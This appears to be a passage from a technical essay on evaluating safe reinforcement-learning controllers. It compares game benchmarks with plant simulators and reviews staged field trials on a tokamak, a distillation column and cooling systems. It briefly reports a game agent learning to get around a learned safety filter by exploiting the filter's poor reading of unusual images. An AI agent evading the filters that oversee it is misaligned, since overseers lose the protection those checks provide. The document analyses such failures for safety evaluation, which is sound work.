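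Defenders of games can accept most of these objections. Tomilin and colleagues write that an agent that excels in HASARD would be nowhere near capable of driving a car or assisting a person. They present the benchmark as a way to study particular difficulties with few resources, such as judging depth and remembering what is out of view. On this view, a game tests whether a mechanism works, and a controller's safety has to be tested separately. They make a stronger claim in their introduction, that the simulations can "effectively extrapolate to real-world challenges", but none of the experiments tests it.

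A game result can support a modest claim about an industrial plant if the evaluator identifies the conditions that produced the result and checks whether the plant shares them. Forgetting in Pong required a neural network that kept learning and rarely saw a catastrophe. Both conditions would hold for an agent that continues to learn in a well-run plant, so the result gives good reason to expect the same problem there. The Blocker's success in Pong required a simple visual rule and 120 examples of attempted catastrophes in a few hours. A chemical plant is unlikely to meet either condition, so that success is much weaker evidence that a Blocker would work there.

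Failures in games therefore tend to be more informative than successes. A single game is enough to show that an agent can learn to get around a learned filter, but many games without such a failure would not rule it out in a plant. A failure can still be specific to the game. The Road Runner agent exploited the Blocker's poor reading of an unusual image, and a filter that reads a few reliable temperature sensors would not have that weakness, though it might have others.

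How well a safety mechanism works can also depend on details that seem unrelated to safety. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced PPO with the similar algorithm TRPO in Precipice Plunge, the average cost of the Lagrangian method rose from 45 to 309, even though they describe constrained methods as independent of the underlying learning algorithm. An engineer who reads that Lagrange multipliers worked in a game therefore needs to know the complete implementation, including the learning algorithm.

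### Whether rankings carry over

Choosing a method for an industrial plant because it performed best in a game assumes that the ranking of methods carries over from the game to the plant. Results so far are mixed on whether it does.

HASARD and CRAX tested many of the same methods. At HASARD's easiest level, PPO-PID earned more reward than PPO-Lag at a lower cost in all six tasks, but in CRAX, PPO-Lag was safe in 96% of settings and PPO-PID in 79%. Results for the other methods were more consistent across the two benchmarks. PPO-Cost and PPO-Sauté were unreliable in both, and P3O tended to earn high rewards but sometimes exceeded the cost limit.

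Different tuning may explain the disagreement between HASARD and CRAX over PPO-PID and PPO-Lag. HASARD used a PPO clip of 0.1, while the main CRAX comparison used 0.3. CRAX's tuning tests showed how much that setting matters.

Andersen and colleagues compared strategy games with an industrial simulator more directly in their 2019 experiments. DVAE-2 came first in the warehouse but in neither strategy game, so anyone choosing a warehouse controller by game scores would have picked the wrong method. These scores measured task performance, not safety. The failure counts in the 2020 study favoured DVAE more consistently, so the safety ranking may be more stable than the performance ranking.

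The aerial platform results give some support for this. CPO had fewer violations than PPO-Lag on the platform, and it also had more violation-free episodes on Wagner and colleagues' Point Goal task. However, both tests involve a wheeled vehicle avoiding hazard zones in closely related simulators, so their agreement is only weak evidence that game results carry over to controlling a distillation column.

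A proper test would run the same methods in several games and several plant simulators, with equal tuning and enough seeds, and compare the rankings by failure rate. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of method i. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. With three methods, as in the 2019 study, two random rankings agree perfectly one time in six. With six methods, ρ has to reach about 0.83 before chance would produce such close agreement less than 5% of the time. The study would therefore need more methods than most comparisons include, or many pairs of games and plants.

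The result would also let engineers express "promising" as a probability. Suppose one new method in ten would reduce failures in a particular plant. If 80% of those methods also reduce failures in a game, and 40% of the other methods do, then a good game result raises the chance that a method will help in the plant from 10% to 18%, and a bad one lowers it to about 4%. With these invented figures, the game helps engineers choose which methods to test next in a plant simulator, though about four out of five methods that do well in the game would still not help in the plant. If the two percentages were equal, a game result would leave the chance at 10%.

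## Checking the argument on real equipment

Once a controller has done well in a plant simulator, engineers can test it on the plant itself. They usually give it more authority in stages, so that an early mistake does little damage. They can use a certifier with a deploy, reject or abstain rule, such as *DEPLOY-RL*, to decide whether a controller should enter plant testing.

### From logged data to full control

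| Stage | Who controls the plant | What the stage can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on logged data | The existing controller, in the past | Proposals that break a limit, mistakes with bad data | What the plant would have done after a different action |
| Shadow running | The existing controller | The same on live data, and late or missing outputs | Errors that build up when the policy is in control |
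| Advice | An operator, who may follow the policy's suggestions | The effects of accepted suggestions | The effects of refused ones |
| Limited control with fallback | The policy, for some equipment or some of the time | How the policy and the plant affect each other | What would have happened without the fallback |
| Full control | The policy, with the protection system behind it | How often the policy needs that protection | Failures too rare for the length of the run |

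Replay quickly exposes a policy that demands an impossible valve position or fails when a reading is missing. To judge an action that the old controller did not take, though, the evaluator needs a model, and the log may not contain enough information to build one, as in Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor study. Let x be a reactor's temperature above its target and u the amount of cooling, and suppose that

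xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.5uₜ

If the existing controller always sets u to 0.8x, every record in the log satisfies xₜ₊₁ = 0.8xₜ. A model that ignores the cooling and predicts 0.8x fits the log perfectly. It also predicts that the reactor's excess temperature will shrink with the cooling off, when it would actually grow by 20% per step.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe this problem in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of cooling plants in large buildings. Their early models' predictions often didn't depend on the actions at all, yet still matched the old controller's records well. They therefore tested each model on a few dozen relationships that engineers already knew, changing one action, holding everything else fixed and checking whether the prediction moved as expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy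 when demand is low and less when it is high. An evaluator can write such tests for hazards too, starting with whether less cooling raises the predicted reactor temperature.

In shadow running, the policy's proposals are only logged while the existing controller keeps correcting the plant, so small errors in the policy never accumulate. A policy that proposes an inflow 0.1 litres per minute too high looks almost perfect at every step, but if it controlled the tank, it would add 60 extra litres in ten hours. Shadow running also tests the policy only on disturbances that occur during the trial. If a dangerous disturbance occurs once a year on average, a month of shadow running has about an 8% chance of including one.

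When an operator enters the policy's suggestions by hand, the evaluator can see the effects of only the suggestions the operator accepts. The operator tends to refuse the ones that look dangerous, so a record without incidents reflects the operator's judgment as well as the policy's. The refusals are probably the most useful part of the log, and each needs a recorded reason.

A fallback hides failures in much the same way. If the existing controller takes over whenever a reactor passes 150 °C, engineers can't tell from the log whether the policy would have started cooling the reactor at 151 °C or caused a runaway. The takeover also has to happen while the existing controller can still bring the reactor back under control.

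### Straight from a simulator to a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to control TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The networks learned entirely in a simulator, then ran on the machine without further adjustment. An advice stage would have been impossible because the network sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

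The simulator included delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets like those of the real machine. It also drew new values for several plasma properties in each episode, within ranges taken from past experiments, and the policy did not receive these values. If a simulated run exceeded a limit, such as the maximum coil current, it ended and the policy received a large negative reward. This penalty trained the policy to stay within the limits but did not guarantee that it would.

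On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma, then handed control to the network for about a second or less. The researchers judged success by accuracy. In the basic test, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in its shape, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. A safety evaluation would also need the largest error, because an average of 0.75 centimetres over that test could include a 5-centimetre error lasting 10 milliseconds.

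The plasma stayed stable mainly because of the policy. In one demonstration, an uncorrected vertical movement would have nearly tripled in about 0.7 milliseconds, too fast for an operator to step in. But the paper's six main demonstrations used different policies for different plasma shapes, so they are evidence that the transfer to real equipment can work, but they don't measure how often it fails. Even six trials of a single policy without a failure would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 39%.

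The machine also had a fault that the simulator's simple power-supply model did not include. When the current in a coil changed direction and the controller requested too little voltage, the supply could get stuck and deliver no current. The researchers changed the reward to discourage coil currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when the current crossed zero. This fix depended on someone knowing about the fault. Quantities such as the plasma's elongation still settled slightly away from their targets.

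A later paper, *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025), covers shutting the plasma down. Recording a prediction before each run is a good habit for any evaluator, because nobody can then adjust the simulator to fit the result and report the close match as a success.

### Thirty-five days on a distillation column

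The best-known trial in a chemical plant went through nearly all the stages. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese automation company, and the chemical company JSR announced that a learned controller had run part of a distillation column for 35 days. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had been setting two valves by hand because they had proved hard to automate.

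The companies first trained the controller in a simulator built from the plant's design information. They then checked it on past data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also checked it on live data, and experienced operators judged its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators also entered the suggested valve settings by hand before the controller took over. The plant kept its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, along with its emergency shutdown system and a plan for AI malfunctions.

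The run lasted 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. The column's products met their specifications and, according to the announcement, "basically, no human intervention was required". The word "basically" allows for some intervention. Operators phoned a manager several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They apparently let it continue, since the run was continuous. An evaluator should still record each call as a near-intervention.

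The announcement gives no count of interlock activations or of times when the liquid level left its range. Even if there were none, the zero-failure bound allows up to 31 such events a year. The controller then stayed in use, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that "no problems were observed" in almost a year of operation. If that means 8,000 hours without a demand on the protection system, the upper limit falls to about 3.3 a year. This is useful evidence, but it does not show that the rate is below one demand a year.

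Combining the two periods may not be valid either. According to the 2023 announcement, one strength was that the same model could stay in use after maintenance changed the plant, but the later account describes a new version that began operating in April 2022, after the maintenance. If the policy changed, the first 840 hours are evidence about the earlier version.

Plant staff were not worried, because they could always stop the AI and return to normal operation. But in normal operation, a skilled person had to adjust these two valves constantly. Operators who no longer do this every day may get worse at it, so the longer the controller works well, the less reliable this fallback could become. One interview answer gives the model's reliability as 100%, which no trial of this length could establish.

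All the information here about the column's performance comes from the companies that built, sold and used the controller. They report 40% less steam use than under manual control but do not compare the column's behaviour with the simulator's predictions. The same limitation applies to a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned agents control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) says the agents were trained in a simulator and introduced in three phases, while the plant's safety functions stayed in use. It reports 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but gives no failure counts. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

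### Cooling systems without a simulator

Su and colleagues report that trials on real equipment are rare in power systems and mostly involve low-risk settings such as buildings. Even in data centres, where cooling is a popular application, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. The available trials show what happens when an agent has to learn without a simulator.

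Luo and colleagues tested their agent at a university and at a commercial building that included shops, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, it considered about 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the effects of each, and the agent kept a combination only if

μ + σ ≤ u

for every upper limit u, where μ is the average prediction and σ measures how much the networks disagree. With a limit of 45 °F on the chilled water, a prediction of 44.5 passes if σ is 0.3 but not if it is 0.7. The agent usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy forecast. On 5% of steps, or about 14 times a day, it tried a promising but uncertain one instead.

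This filter could guarantee the 59 constraints on the settings, but could only predict whether the plant would satisfy another 24 on temperatures, flows and other measurements. The building's management system could also change an unsafe command before it reached the equipment. Control returned automatically to the existing rules if the agent broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no acceptable action, and staff could switch the agent off at any time. The agent did not learn how many chillers to run, the decision with the longest delay. Hand-written rules decided this because a chiller could start or stop only once in two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

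The agent and the existing controller took turns, one day each, for three months at each site. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and Luo and colleagues describe its rate of meeting the 24 constraints as comparable to the existing controller's. Four features of the trial make this comparison hard to turn into a failure rate:

- The automatic return to the old rules cut the agent's worst violations short, and the old controller then had to deal with the rest.
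- The agent retrained every day, so the roughly 45 days of operation at each site tested a series of slightly different policies.
- The team excluded the two hours after each change of controller. This makes sense for comparing energy use, but a handover is a likely time for something to go wrong.
- Some constraints proved too tight for either controller, and the team relaxed them. A fair count would apply the final limits to both controllers' complete records.

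The agent also learned to work around badly calibrated sensors. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor that the constraint used, so the agent set the chiller to 47 °F to get a main reading of 45 °F. This saved energy and was correct if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor was reading 2 °F too low, the water was over the limit but the log showed no violation.

Company accounts of such systems need outside scrutiny. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving in data centre cooling because it was neither peer-reviewed nor reproducible. The paper by Luo and colleagues is far more detailed, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work it reports as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

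*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, run in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. A policy trained on the centre's records controlled the fans and water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms. The operator first let it control 4 of the 10 or 11 units in a room, then 6 and finally all of them. The aisles that supply cold air to the servers had to stay below 25 °C. The policy cut the ratio of cooling energy to server energy by 14% to 21%, with no violations in over 2,000 hours.

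These hours are not equally strong evidence of safety, because when the policy controlled only four units, PID controllers ran the rest and could compensate for its mistakes. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) warns that partial control can also distort energy results. The policy controlled every unit for only about 79 hours of the main comparison. If no violations occur in 2,000 hours, the upper limit on the violation rate is 13 a year, but for 79 hours it is about 330. The PID controllers also kept temperatures below 25 °C in a 14-day comparison, so the violation count does not show which controller is safer.

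A small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit gave a better comparison of safety. Zhan and colleagues lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Two other learning methods did poorly at staying under the limit, while theirs never exceeded it. Such a test room is a valuable extra stage because it has real sensors and delays but can be allowed to overheat.

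In an ordinary house, failures are mild enough that researchers can wait for occupants to complain. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) compares a learned controller with an MPC, each of which ran a heat pump through its thermostat for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Energy savings were similar, at 20.9% for the learned controller and 18.1% for the MPC, but the learned controller kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, once while it was still adapting and twice midway through the month. The difference in comfort complaints could be due to chance. Even if nobody complained under the MPC, all three complaints would fall in the learned controller's month one time in eight if the two controllers were equally likely to cause them. Still, a month adds substantially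 to the earlier field tests of learned controllers in homes that Mulayim and colleagues found, which total only 43 days.

They also cite a comparison in a commercial building in which controllers often failed because of communication errors rather than their algorithms. A simulator cannot produce these failures unless it simulates lost connections.

### Who prevented the accident

None of these accounts describes an accident, but the policy is only one possible reason. Imagine a plant in which the policy causes 40 dangerous situations in a year:

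| Layer | Situations that reach it | Situations it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 40 | 25 |
| Automatic fallback | 15 | 12 |
| Interlocks | 3 | 3 |

The company could truthfully report a year without accidents. But that success could weaken one of the layers of protection behind it, if the operators came to trust the policy and stopped watching closely. If the fallback still stopped four situations in five, it would catch 32 of the 40, and the interlocks would have to stop 8 instead of 3. This is a realistic concern, because Yokogawa lists less manual intervention among the benefits at Fadhili.

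A fallback controller can account for a large part of a system's safety. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) simulated electricity distribution with a conventional optimizer that took over when the learned controller's neural networks were too uncertain. At one setting, the fallback rate was 61.5%, and the handovers removed 88.0% of the gap in constraint cost between the two controllers. Reporting only the final cost would credit the learned controller with safety that came largely from the optimizer.

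*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore requires researchers to report how often robots use a fallback, as well as the collision rate. Its robots try four fallbacks in order: stop, back up to an earlier safe position, plan again, and ask a person to take over. The paper counts how often a robot reaches each one. A plant could likewise count filter corrections (like those in the simulated microgrid), refused suggestions, manual takeovers, automatic takeovers and interlock activations.

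To see what the policy would do without the protection, an evaluator can restart a simulator from the state just before each takeover and leave the policy in control. Switching off the protection in a real plant is not an option. If the policy recovers in 36 of 40 cases, most takeovers were probably cautious, and the other four deserve close study.

The answer is only as reliable as the simulator, so the evaluator should first start the simulator from the plant's state an hour before each takeover, replay the recorded actions and disturbances, and check that it reaches the same dangerous state the plant did.
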